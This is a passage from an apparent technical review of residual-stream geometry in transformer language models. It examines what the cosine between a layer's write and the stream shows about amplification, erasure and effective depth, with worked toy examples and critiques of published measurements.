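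Heimersheim and Turner's favoured explanation for this growth is that overshadowing old information is easier than cancelling it. To cancel a vector, a block has to write its negative at the right length, which it cannot determine from its normalised input. Writing new information a little larger each time doesn't require knowing that length. They saw irregular growth curves at the first position in a text, which fits this explanation. That position cannot attend to any other, so its state is the same every time and a model can learn its length. They were more surprised that the stream shortened over some layers in several of EleutherAI's models, which requires cosines below $-r/2$.

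More recently, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reported the mean length of the stream in Google's Gemma 2 27B as it processed short stories. The length was about 940 after the first layer, 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 after the last, a 46-fold increase that averages about 9 percent per layer. Gemma 2 normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream, but this evidently does not prevent growth. The learned factors $\gamma$ applied after normalisation can be large, and Figliolia and Millidge point out that training usually exempts them from weight decay, the penalty that keeps other weights small.

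The growth in Gemma's mean state length has one large interruption, a fall from 29,200 to 25,100 between layers 42 and 43 (counting from zero). Hollowell attributes this to the model's final normalisation, but that comes after the last layer, so the shortening must come from what layer 43 wrote. A write can reduce a state to 86 percent of its length only if $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ is at most 0.86, so the layer's cosine must have been −0.51 or lower for at least some tokens.

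Oh et al. observed streams shortening over training rather than over depth. In small vision transformers, the squared length of the state entering a block typically rose to a peak and then fell, while the cosine between the block's output and that state dropped, often below zero. This fits the length formula, though the cosines at a block affect the length of later states, not of the state entering that block.

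Researchers who design new architectures often treat the stream's growth as a defect. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) calls it "PreNorm dilution": later layers must produce ever larger outputs to keep the same influence. Figliolia and Millidge added up the angles by which successive layers turned the stream in standard transformers with 18 to 40 layers, and found that the total rose less than proportionally with the number of layers. But a stream that starts out longer is not necessarily better. In a test described in *SiameseNorm* (2026), normalising the embedding raised the stream's initial length from about 2 to about 45 and flattened the growth in the early layers, but perplexity got worse by 0.4. A write of length 1 at right angles turns a stream of length 2 by 27 degrees and a stream of length 45 by just over 1 degree, so the change may have left the early layers with too little influence,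 though the experiment does not establish that.

### Why a cosine needs its relative write size

RMSNorm makes the streams (3, 4) and (30, 40) from the earlier example identical. If a block returns (−3, 0) for both, the cosine is −0.6 each time. The write removes the short stream's entire first coordinate and turns the state by 37 degrees, but it removes only a tenth of the long stream's first coordinate and turns the state by 3 degrees. The cosine doesn't measure the relative write size, which is 0.6 for the short stream and 0.06 for the long one.

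Plotting $r$, the length of a write relative to the stream, beside the cosine $c$ shows changes in both length and direction. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) does this for models from the Qwen, Phi, Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia families. In most of these models, the later layers' writes became smaller relative to the stream as they became more aligned with it. The rising cosine alone doesn't show that these layers rescale the stream more, because the amount of rescaling depends on the product $rc$. If $c$ rises from 0.05 to 0.3 while $r$ falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the parallel part is 1.5 percent of the stream's length at both ends, while the orthogonal part shrinks to about a sixth of its former relative size.

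For a single token, $c$ and $r$ can also be worked out from two numbers that researchers report more often, the ratio $g$ of the new length to the old and the turning angle. The component of the new state along the old one is $g\cos\varphi$, so

$$rc = g\cos\varphi - 1, \qquad r\sqrt{1-c^2} = g\sin\varphi.$$

The cosine is positive exactly when $g\cos\varphi$ is greater than 1. A stream that grows by 2 percent while turning 15 degrees has $g\cos\varphi = 0.985$, so the write that caused this change had a cosine of about −0.06. This calculation requires $g$ and $\varphi$ from the same token. Averages over many tokens give only a rough answer because the formulas are not linear.

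## Reading the sign as amplification, suppression or a new feature

According to Csordás and colleagues, when features are orthogonal, a cosine $c$ of zero means the block writes a new feature, a negative $c$ means it erases features, and a positive $c$ means it strengthens an existing feature. Hu and colleagues repeat this interpretation without the orthogonality condition, as do Tan and colleagues, who call erasing "suppression" and strengthening "amplification".

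Tan and colleagues also write that the MLPs in the middle layers of Qwen models suppress "vague signals". A negative cosine can't show that what the block reduced was vague. Their measurements of how each block changes the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the predictions decoded from the stream might be relevant, but then the claim depends on the entropy, and the sign doesn't support it.

The common reading is exactly right for a write that contains a single feature. Suppose a block writes some positive amount of a feature with direction $g$, where $g$ has length 1. Then

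$$c = \frac{g \cdot h}{|h|},$$

and $g \cdot h$ is the amount of that feature a later block would find by taking a dot product with the stream as it was before the write. If $c$ is positive, some of the feature was already there and the block has added more. If $c$ is zero, there was none. If the block subtracts the feature instead, the signs swap, and removing a feature that is present gives a negative cosine. Most of the trouble comes from writes that change several features at once.

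### Writes that change several features

The earlier two-feature stream held 4 units of "French" and 3 of "plural". Call the plural direction $f_1$ and the French direction $f_2$, so that $h = 3f_1 + 4f_2$, and let $f_3$ be a third direction, "formal", which the stream does not yet contain. All three have length 1 and are at right angles. If $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the stream and $y_i$ is the amount the block writes, then

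$$c = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}.$$

Each feature the write strengthens adds to the numerator, and each one it weakens subtracts from it, in proportion to how strong the feature already was. A new feature has $x_i = 0$, so it adds nothing to the numerator but increases the denominator.

| Write | Cosine $c$ | Plural (was 3) | French (was 4) | Formal (was 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
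| $-3f_1$ | −0.60 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| $-3f_1 + 6f_3$ | −0.27 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| $-3f_1 + 2f_2$ | −0.06 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| $-3f_1 + 2.25f_2$ | 0 | 0 | 6.25 | 0 |
| $-3f_1 + 4f_2$ | 0.28 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| $2f_3$ | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

*Six writes to the stream $3f_1 + 4f_2$, and the strength of each feature afterwards.*

All but the last of these writes erase "plural" completely, yet their cosines run from −0.60 to +0.28. The write $-3f_1 + 2.25f_2$ adds no new feature, but its cosine is exactly 0, which is supposed to mean that it does. It erases "plural" and strengthens "French" by just enough that their contributions to the numerator cancel. Approximate cancellation can also mislead, since adding anything from 1.5 to 3 units of "French" to $-3f_1$ keeps the cosine between −0.18 and +0.14.

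There is some evidence that real layers combine effects in this way. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, computed how a layer's write responds to small changes in its input. They looked at pairs of neighbouring layers in which the later layer's write opposed the earlier one's, and at the directions that made up the largest parts of the earlier write. The responses clustered around two values, −1 and 0.5. At −1, an extra unit in some direction makes the layer write one unit less of it, which is a full reversal. At 0.5, the layer adds half a unit more. If a block treated "plural" and "French" like this, it would write $-3f_1 + 2f_2$, and the cosine would be −0.06. (A layer's response to a small change is not the same thing as its whole write, so this only illustrates how such a mixture would look.)

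Csordás and colleagues give two limitations of their reading in a footnote. Models may rely heavily on superposition, where features overlap, so the intuition might not fully carry over. Also, if a model erases or strengthens features while writing new ones, the new ones will not show up in the cosine. The write $-3f_1 + 6f_3$ is an example. The new "formal" feature makes up four-fifths of its squared length, but the cosine is still negative. Adding "formal" moves the cosine from −0.60 to −0.27, but no amount of it can bring the cosine to zero or make it positive. Getting to −0.05 takes about 36 units of "formal", 12 times the amount of "plural" erased. Cancellation between existing features is a separate problem, since it can happen without superposition or new features.

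Strong features also affect the cosine more than weak ones. Suppose the stream contains 50 units of a fourth feature $f_4$ in addition to "plural" and "French", and a block writes $-3f_1 - 4f_2 + 0.6f_4$. The cosine is +0.02, even though the block has erased two of the three features and strengthened the third by only 1.2 percent.

### What the parallel part does to each feature

The cosine $c$ cannot identify a feature because the parallel part of the block's output multiplies every feature in the stream by the same factor, $1 + rc$, whichever feature the block's weights act on.

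Three very different writes show what this leaves open. Each has length 3 and a cosine of −0.6 with $h = 3f_1 + 4f_2$, so $r$ is also the same for all of them:

- $-3f_1$ removes "plural" and leaves "French" at 4.
- $0.84f_1 - 2.88f_2$ raises "plural" to 3.84 and cuts "French" to 1.12.
- $-1.08f_1 - 1.44f_2 + 2.4f_3$ weakens both old features by 36 percent and writes 2.4 units of "formal".

In all three writes, the parallel part is $-0.36h$, which reduces both "plural" and "French" by 36 percent. The writes differ only in their orthogonal parts. For $-3f_1$, the orthogonal part is $-1.92f_1 + 1.44f_2$, which removes the rest of "plural" and restores what the parallel part removed from "French".

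This makes it risky to equate the orthogonal part with new content. Oh and colleagues call it the "novel" part of a block's output, and He and colleagues describe it as redirecting the state into new semantic subspaces. The state does turn in a new direction, but both $-1.92f_1 + 1.44f_2$ and the entire write $-3f_1 + 2.25f_2$, which has no parallel part, contain only features that were already in the stream. A block that strengthens or weakens one feature relative to another always needs an orthogonal part. A write with $c = 1$, which seems the clearest case of amplification, keeps all the features in the same proportions.

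Because of normalisation, a write at right angles to the stream can weaken features it doesn't touch. Suppose a block writes $12f_3$ to the toy stream. The cosine is 0 and "plural" stays at 3, but the stream's length grows from 5 to 13. Dividing by the length now gives a "plural" component of 0.23 instead of 0.60, so the next block reads much less of it. Typical writes are far shorter. If this one were 0.3 times as long as the stream, the old features would lose about 4 percent of their normalised strength, though such losses can add up over many layers. Whether the block has suppressed "plural" therefore depends on whether one measures the stream itself or the normalised copy that blocks read.

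### A small cosine can be a complete deletion

When a write removes a single feature, the cosine depends on that feature's share of the stream, not on how much of the feature the block removes. A cosine of −0.6 therefore does not necessarily indicate stronger erasure than −0.1.

Let the stream contain $k$ orthogonal features, all with strength 1, so that its length is $\sqrt{k}$. A block that deletes the first one writes $-f_1$, and

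$$c = \frac{-f_1 \cdot h}{|f_1|\,|h|} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Completely deleting one of 25 equally strong features gives a cosine of −0.2. The cosine is −0.1 with 100 features and −0.05 with 400. If the strengths are unequal, the cosine for deleting feature $j$ is $-x_j/|h|$. Patrawala and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a vector into a limited number of features, usually describe a single layer's write with fewer than 500. It is therefore plausible that the stream holds a few hundred features, although the number could differ from that for a single write. Distinguishing cosines this small from chance requires a baseline.

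Deleting several features makes the cosine more negative, but only slowly. If a block deletes $m$ of the $k$ equal features, $c = -\sqrt{m/k}$, so a cosine of −0.5 corresponds to deleting a quarter of them.

The cosine does not measure how much of a feature a write removes. In the stream of 100 features, $-0.1f_1$, $-f_1$ and $-2f_1$ all have a cosine of −0.1, but the first weakens the feature by a tenth, the second deletes it, and the third reverses it, leaving it at −1. The relative write size distinguishes them, with values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2.

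Even $c$ and $r$ together aren't enough to tell whether a block has deleted a feature. At $c = -0.1$ and $r = 0.1$, the block may have deleted one of 100 features and left the rest unchanged, or it may have weakened all 100 by 1 percent and written a new feature almost as long as the one deleted in the first case. "Mild suppression" would describe the first case poorly and leave out the new feature, which makes up most of the write in the second.

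### Features that overlap

With superposition, a block can get a non-zero cosine while writing only one new feature. Let $g$ be a new feature that is at right angles to "French" but has a cosine of 0.3 with "plural". A block that writes one unit of $g$ to $3f_1 + 4f_2$ has a dot product of $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$ with the stream, and

$$c = \frac{0.9}{5} = 0.18.$$

Under the common reading, this would count as amplification, even though the block has not added any $f_1$. With an overlap of −0.3, the cosine would be −0.18, which would count as erasure.

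Whether this reading is wrong depends on how we define a feature's strength. If strength is the feature's coefficient in the sum that makes up the stream, "plural" stays at 3 and $g$ goes from 0 to 1. If we instead use the dot product of the stream with the feature's direction, "plural" rises from 3 to 3.3, and $g$ was already at 0.9 before the block wrote anything. The positive sign then correctly indicates amplification, and $g$ is not a new feature. Blocks read the stream through dot products, which favours the dot-product definition, but they also apply non-linear functions that can filter out small overlaps.

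Small overlaps can add up. If a new direction has a cosine of only 0.05 with each feature in the earlier stream of 100 equal features, its cosine with the whole stream is 0.5. If half of those overlaps were negative instead, they would cancel and the cosine would be 0.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that when features share dimensions in this way, changing one inevitably disturbs others. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, measured such disturbances in two Llama models. They built 32 directions from pairs of opposites such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. The directions were far from orthogonal: three principal components accounted for over 45 percent of the variance among them in the 3B model and over 33 percent in the 70B model, compared with about 9 percent for orthogonal directions. They then added one direction at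 a time to the stream at a word's position, scaled to a third of the stream's length, and asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. Making a word more "beautiful", for example, also shifted its rating on soft–hard. Across pairs of scales, the size of these side effects followed the cosine between the directions. So overlap with an existing feature can change what the model does, at least for additions this large. However, these scales are related in meaning, and two features picked at random may well overlap less.

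Overlap between directions may also be useful, although Elhage and colleagues treated it as a drawback. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress a record of which of 10,000 words occurred in a Wikipedia passage. The network gave overlapping directions to words that tend to occur together, so the presence of "December" helped it to recover "Christmas". If a language model stores words like this, a block that writes "Christmas" into a stream that already contains "December" will have a positive cosine. The block is both adding something new and strengthening what a dot product with "December" would return, which the common reading treats as alternatives.

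A feature can also arise from the stream and the write jointly. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, used sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M to find triples made up of a feature in the stream, a feature in the MLP's write and a feature in the resulting state. In 38,125 triples, removing the written feature changed the resulting one by at least two standard deviations. In 88 percent of those, the resulting feature's direction had a cosine below 0.7 with both of the others. A cosine of 0.7 is a demanding threshold for similarity, but with a cutoff of 0.4 the share was still 62 percent. These cosines compare single features, not a whole write and the stream, so they don't directly test residual cosine similarity. They do suggest that a write can activate an existing feature without being at a small angle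 to it.

### What a consistent sign does show

The best defence of the common reading is that its users don't rely on single tokens. Any of the toy writes could occur at one token by coincidence. But if a block's writes were unrelated to its incoming states, their cosines should scatter around zero as the text changes, so a cosine that stays negative over many different tokens needs an explanation. Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern of signs over depth in all the Llama and Qwen models they tested, and Hu and colleagues found it in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Blocks can also literally erase, through the memory management mentioned earlier, which *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* calls "clean-up".

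This is a good reason to take the regularity seriously, but it does not show what the block is doing. A block would have a negative cosine at every token if it deleted a different feature each time, scaled the whole stream down slightly, or always wrote against one fixed direction that all the states share. Only the first fits the ordinary meaning of "erasing features". To find out what a block cancels, researchers have to compare its write with individual earlier writes.

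Some conclusions do follow from the sign alone, even with superposition. Write the stream as a sum of features with positive strengths, $h = \sum_j x_j f_j$. Then

$$u \cdot h = \sum_j x_j\,(u \cdot f_j),$$

whether or not the features overlap. If $c$ is negative, at least one term on the right must be negative, so for at least one feature in the stream, the write lowers the dot product between the stream and that feature's direction. If $c$ is positive, the write raises at least one of these dot products. When $c$ is zero, either none of them changed or some rose while others fell. For an average over tokens, a negative value guarantees a fall at some of the tokens, though not at most of them.

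The sign does not show which feature's dot product fell, how many did, or by how much. It also does not show whether the block wrote something new, but the size of the cosine limits how much of the write can be new. Because the incoming state lies within the space spanned by the features already present, at most $1 - c^2$ of the write's squared length can lie outside that space, where $c$ is the cosine. At a cosine of 0.9 or −0.9, at most 19 percent can be in new directions. At 0.2 or −0.2, the limit is 96 percent, which rules out very little.

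## What has been measured across the depth of language models

In Llama 3.1 70B, the average cosine changes sign more than once with depth. Csordás and colleagues, using 10 GSM8K problems, found it close to zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a stretch after that, and mostly negative through the rest of the first half. Around the middle of the 80 layers it turned positive quite abruptly, and from there on the layers mostly wrote in the direction the stream already pointed. The paper shows these averages only in a chart, so the order of the signs is more certain than the size of the cosines.

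The relative write size changes at about the same depth. It is fairly steady through the first half, drops sharply near the middle and grows again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected, because the stream lengthens with depth and weight decay discourages later blocks from learning larger weights to compensate. But these effects would produce a gradual decline, and Csordás and colleagues found a sudden one in Llama.

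They ran the same measurements on Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and on three Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The signs followed a similar order in all of them, but the write sizes differed. The later layers' writes shrank less relative to the stream in Qwen 3 than in Llama, especially in the 14B model, and in the 32B model the early layers contributed less than the late ones. So the cosine can turn positive even in a model whose late writes don't shrink the way Llama's do.

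### Attention and MLP blocks

In Llama 3.1 70B, the mid-depth drop in write size is steepest for attention. Tan and colleagues give the clearest separate account of attention and MLP cosines, which they plotted for several Qwen models. Attention consistently wrote along the stream in Qwen3, but its cosines were noticeably smaller in Qwen2.5. In both generations, MLP writes were roughly at right angles to the stream in the lower layers, against it in the middle and along it in the upper layers. The cosines shifted sharply in the last layer of every model. Their appendix reports these results in words and a chart, without averages or a sample size.

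If attention's writes in Qwen3 have positive cosine similarity with the residual stream at every layer, then the MLPs must cause the run of negative values that Csordás and colleagues found in the same model family. The value for a whole layer can hide this because the longer write counts for more, so an MLP that erases can outweigh an attention block that amplifies.

Tan and colleagues relate the change in the MLP's cosine across layers to their entropy measurements. In Qwen3-4B, the MLPs raised the entropy of the decoded predictions in layers 1 to 6, left it about the same in layers 7 to 26 and lowered it in layers 27 to 36. The match with the cosines is suggestive, but they compared the entropy of a normalised input with that of a raw output, and the length of a raw vector affects its entropy. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, while a vector a tenth as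 long in the same direction gives logits of 0.2 and 0 and probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. A block can therefore seem to raise the entropy just by writing a short vector. The match is also loose for attention, which raised the entropy in Qwen3 and lowered it in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although the cosines in Qwen2.5 were only smaller than those in Qwen3.

### A replication on 29 smaller models

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* repeats the whole-layer measurement on 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using short stories about family relations generated with CLUTRR. In a two-hop story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's …" with "daughter". The researchers generated 100 stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops and computed the cosine both at the final token and averaged over all tokens.

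In most of the models, the layers' writes were nearly at right angles to the stream in the middle of the network and became more aligned with it later. This agrees with what Csordás and colleagues found in the upper layers, but writes nearly at right angles are a weaker result than the "mostly erasing" writes they reported. The replication can't resolve this difference because it measures each layer's attention and MLP together, and an amplifying attention block and an erasing MLP could cancel to give a value near zero. Its charts also omit the first quarter of the layers and the last layer, where the early positive phase and the final jump would appear, because the writes there are so large that they would compress the rest of the plot.

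The main exception is Phi-1, where the trend seemed to run the other way. Microsoft trained this 1.3-billion-parameter model mostly on Python code. Phi-1.5 has the same number of parameters and layers but was not singled out as an exception, so the cause may well be Phi-1's training rather than its architecture. Model families also differ in other measurements. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers wrote opposing vectors through the first two-thirds of some models but not of others.

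### Skipping a layer

Cosines and lengths describe a write but not what depends on it. Csordás and colleagues tested that by intervening. To skip layer $s$, they passed the state that entered it straight on to layer $s+1$ and let the rest of the model run as usual. For every later layer $l$, they then compared the write in the altered run (marked with a bar) with the write in the normal run:

$$\frac{|(h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1}-\bar{h}_l)|}{|h_{l+1}-h_l|}.$$

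If a layer normally writes (2, 0) and writes (2, 0.5) after the skip, the relative change is 0.25. The reported result is the maximum over all tokens and prompts, since some layers might matter only rarely. A low result therefore means that no token in the sample showed a large change, but a high result could come from a single token.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' writes considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. But skipping a late layer changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the late layers are important for the current prediction but work mostly independently of each other.

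A variant of the test isolates the effect on future tokens. The researchers picked a position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured the changes only after it. Any effect has to travel through the attention blocks of later layers. Layers in the second half, apart from a few near the very top, had barely any effect on later positions. Second-half layers also affected future predictions much less than first-half layers did.

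The architecture causes some of this decline. No attention block reads what the last layer writes, so skipping that layer can't affect any other position. A layer near the top has few attention blocks above it to carry what it writes to other positions. But a layer in the middle of an 80-layer model has about 40 above it, so the architecture doesn't explain why the effect falls off there.

The drop in write size explains more of the weak effect that late layers have on each other. A short write turns the stream only a little, so skipping it changes the later blocks' input less. The weak effect and the small relative size of late writes are therefore partly the same finding. But size can't explain everything, because skipping those short writes changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping longer ones did. Late writes probably point in directions that the output layer responds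 to strongly and most of the remaining blocks do not. The small effect on later blocks and the large effect on the output are together better evidence for a division of labour than either result alone.

The future-token results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and in an instruction-tuned version of the 70B model, and weaker in Qwen 3. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied a similar test to protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words. In models with at least 150 million parameters, skipping many of the late layers had only minor effects on other positions. In the models that don't generate from left to right, some early layers also had little effect.

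Csordás and colleagues also applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. They measured how far each layer's prediction was from the final one using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and counted how many of the top five tokens the two predictions shared. The divergence started to fall and the overlap started to rise sharply at about the depth where the cosine turns positive and the skipping effects weaken. They inferred from this agreement that the second half of the network incrementally refines the predicted distribution.

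### Effective depth as a single number

To compare models, Hu and colleagues reduced each cosine profile to a ratio, the effective depth (the layer where the averaged cosine turns positive) divided by the number of layers. They used Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each size they took a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a version that DeepSeek had trained further on long reasoning texts written by its R1 model. They ran all twelve models on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), GSM8K and AIME24 (problems from a demanding high-school mathematics contest). In the 32B base model on GSM8K, the averaged cosine turns positive at layer 46, counting from zero, so the ratio is 47/64, or 0.73.

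Of the 36 ratios, 32 lie between 0.61 and 0.75. The 14B models gave 0.56 to 0.58 on HellaSwag, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave 0.43 on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues also computed effective depth in two ways from the logit lens. One is the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction drops below half its maximum, and the other is the layer where the overlap between the top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. These give higher ratios, from 0.75 to 0.95 for the divergence (with one exception) and from 0.86 to 0.97 for the overlap.

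| Model | Layers | Cosine crossing | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
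| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.86 |

*Effective depth on GSM8K as a share of all layers, by three definitions. The last two rows contain the outliers.*

The definitions disagree because they measure different things. The crossing depends on the angle between a write and the stream and doesn't involve the output layer. The logit lens depends on whether the output layer can already decode the stream, which may not be possible even when the stream contains the relevant information in another form. Qwen2.5 seems to be an extreme case, since *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* found that its answers became decodable later than those of any other family tested. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary. Requiring the overlap to exceed 0.5 instead of 0.3 would keep the effective depth the same or raise it, even though the model hadn't changed.

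Hu and colleagues describe a profile that starts near zero, rises, falls below zero and becomes positive again. If the starting values are slightly negative, the curve crosses from negative to positive at least twice. For example, in a seven-layer model with averages of −0.01, 0.04, −0.05, −0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and 0.06, the curve would turn positive at the second, fifth and seventh layers, giving ratios of 0.29, 0.71 and 1. The published rule does not specify which crossing counts. A brief rise above zero could explain the 0.43 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose crossing was at layer 11 on GSM8K and at layer 16 on both other datasets.

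The logit-lens rule has a similar weakness. For the smallest DeepSeek model, it put the effective depth at layer 1 on GSM8K, layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 24 on AIME24. A single very high divergence at the bottom can produce an estimate of layer 1, because the threshold is half the maximum divergence and the next layer may already be below it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, particularly the logit-lens ones.

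They conclude that the ratio stays about the same as models grow, so larger models have more layers above the crossing. Averaged over versions and datasets, the cosine ratios are 0.64, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.70 from the smallest size to the largest. These ratios are fairly stable, but the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, so the comparison covers only three different depths. Their finding about reasoning models looks better supported. On GSM8K, the cosine crossing came two to four layers earlier in each of the four DeepSeek versions than in the instruction-tuned model of the same size.

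### Whether harder problems use more layers

Hu and colleagues found little sign that models leave layers idle on easy text and use them on harder text. Their cosine ratios average 0.62 on HellaSwag and 0.66 on both GSM8K and AIME24. In the 14B models, the crossing came three to five layers later on the maths datasets than on HellaSwag. This shift may not be due to difficulty, because HellaSwag also differs from the maths datasets in subject, and the crossing came no later on AIME24 than on GSM8K, although AIME24 is far harder.

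Csordás and colleagues looked for the same thing with a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on future tokens. With effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at layers 1, 2 and 3, the score is 1.7. They computed it on MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, and on MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of reasoning steps, with 20 examples per level. The score didn't rise with difficulty on either. It would miss one kind of change, though. If a harder problem doubled the effect of every layer, the score would stay the same.

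The family stories allow a tighter test because each has an exact number of hops and a single-token answer. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer first appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed no difference.

The researchers also used causal patching, which copies a state from one run of a model into another to test what information it carries. They changed the model's answer by changing one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father". They then restored the original state at a single token and layer and measured how much this recovered the original answer. If restoring the state at the changed word no longer helps recover the answer after some layer, the information has moved to other positions. This happened at lower layers in longer stories,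 and the models generally combined information over more layers as the stories got longer. The information also reached the final token earlier in longer stories, but this result did not recur in stories with a wider mix of relations. The sample was small, with at most 30 stories per setting.

The effect was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models that the researchers had finetuned on the task. In these, the cosine between a layer's write and the stream was markedly lower for longer stories in almost every size and training setup. The models finetuned by updating all the weights used the most depth, but lost their general language ability. Without finetuning, the cosine differed little between short and long stories, and the differences varied across model families, even though patching showed a change in how the same models used their layers. So the lack of a shift in Hu and colleagues' average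 cosines is weak evidence that models can't adapt their depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* makes a similar criticism, and adds that those averages cover many tokens of loosely comparable tasks.

The number of layers a model needs can also vary within an answer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that when a model recalls a fact that takes several tokens to state, the first token needs more layers than the rest. Averaging over the whole answer would hide this difference.

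### Whether the late layers go to waste

Csordás and colleagues fitted a regression to 132 base models on a public leaderboard and found that greater depth predicted better performance with high statistical significance, even after controlling for the widths of the residual stream and the MLPs. They suspect that deeper models mostly do the same computation in smaller steps. To test this, they trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen2.5 14B, and found that the maps were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth. This is expected if the larger model stretches out the smaller one's computation, but they tested only one pair of models, and a linear map can match two layers well overall while missing a small part that is new in the larger model.

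*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with 12 to 32 layers and otherwise identical settings. It counts a layer as useful if replacing that layer alone with its best linear approximation raises the model's loss by more than 10 percent. The useful share fell from 0.75 at 12 layers to 0.53 at 32, while the number of useful layers rose to 18 in the deepest model. (The paper's table lists all 12 layers of the shallowest model as useful, which doesn't match a share of 0.75, but the number rises either way.) Perplexity improved from 13.72 to 13.47, so adding layers still helped, but with diminishing returns. The deepest model also had about two and a half times as many parameters as the shallowest, so depth may not account for all of the gain.

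*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separated depth from size by keeping models at about 400 million parameters and making them narrower as they got deeper. In a standard pre-norm transformer, going from 16 to 32 layers raised the validation loss slightly, from 2.759 to 2.782. With hyper-connections, which keep several residual streams and mix them, the same change lowered the loss from 2.729 to 2.699. The loss also fell, from 2.751 to 2.718, in a design that lets each layer attend to the outputs of all earlier layers. Both designs kept improving up to 70 layers, although hyper-connections showed no such clear benefit at 1.6 billion parameters. The poor return on extra depth is therefore at least partly due to the standard residual stream, rather than to deep networks in general.

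Some low estimates of effective depth are not evidence of waste. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) uses the name for a different quantity and measures it in 16 models on 10,000 passages of web text. It amounts to 1 divided by the average similarity between the states at all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. The result would be 1 if all the states were identical, and the number of layers, $L$, if states at different layers had zero similarity.

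Now suppose that every layer writes something entirely new, with all writes equally large and uncorrelated, and that the stream starts from zero. The state after layer $i$ consists of $i$ writes. The state after a later layer $j$ contains those same writes and $j-i$ others, which gives a similarity of $i/j$. Averaging over all pairs gives an effective depth of

$$\frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which is less than 2 however deep the network is. For 64 layers it is 1.97. Gahtan and colleagues measured 1.34 in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, and 15 of their 16 models came out below the value for uncorrelated writes. They trace most of the gap to correlations between the layers' writes. An untrained network with the same architecture as Qwen3.5-27B gave nearly the same result as the trained one. A value of 1.34 therefore can't mean that the model uses only one or two of its layers.

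### What the sign change adds to the case for refinement

The claim that late layers mostly refine the current prediction rests on the skipping tests and the logit lens. The change of sign adds little support, because the sign depends only on the parallel part of a write. That part changes the stream's length, which the logit lens normalises away before decoding, so any refinement the lens detects must come from the orthogonal part. A longer stream might stabilise a prediction against later writes, but stabilising a prediction is different from refining it, and the effect is small when writes are as short as they are in the late layers.

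Models with similar cosine profiles can use their layers differently. Qwen 3 32B's profile looks much like those of the other models that Csordás and colleagues tested, but in the skipping tests, its early layers did not seem to build on each other's results from previous tokens. They accumulated information in the residual stream until around layer 40, where the model began to combine information across positions, mostly in one layer. Its late layers had the usual weak effect on future predictions.

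The cosine also doesn't always turn positive at the depth where the stream's decoded prediction starts to approach the final one. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two depths are about the same, as measured with the logit lens. In the 32B Qwen2.5 base model on GSM8K, Hu and colleagues found that the cosine turned positive at layer 46, but the decoded prediction's divergence from the final one fell below half its maximum only at layer 57. The layers in between may have been computing an answer that the output layer could not yet decode, or the sign change may have little to do with the prediction.

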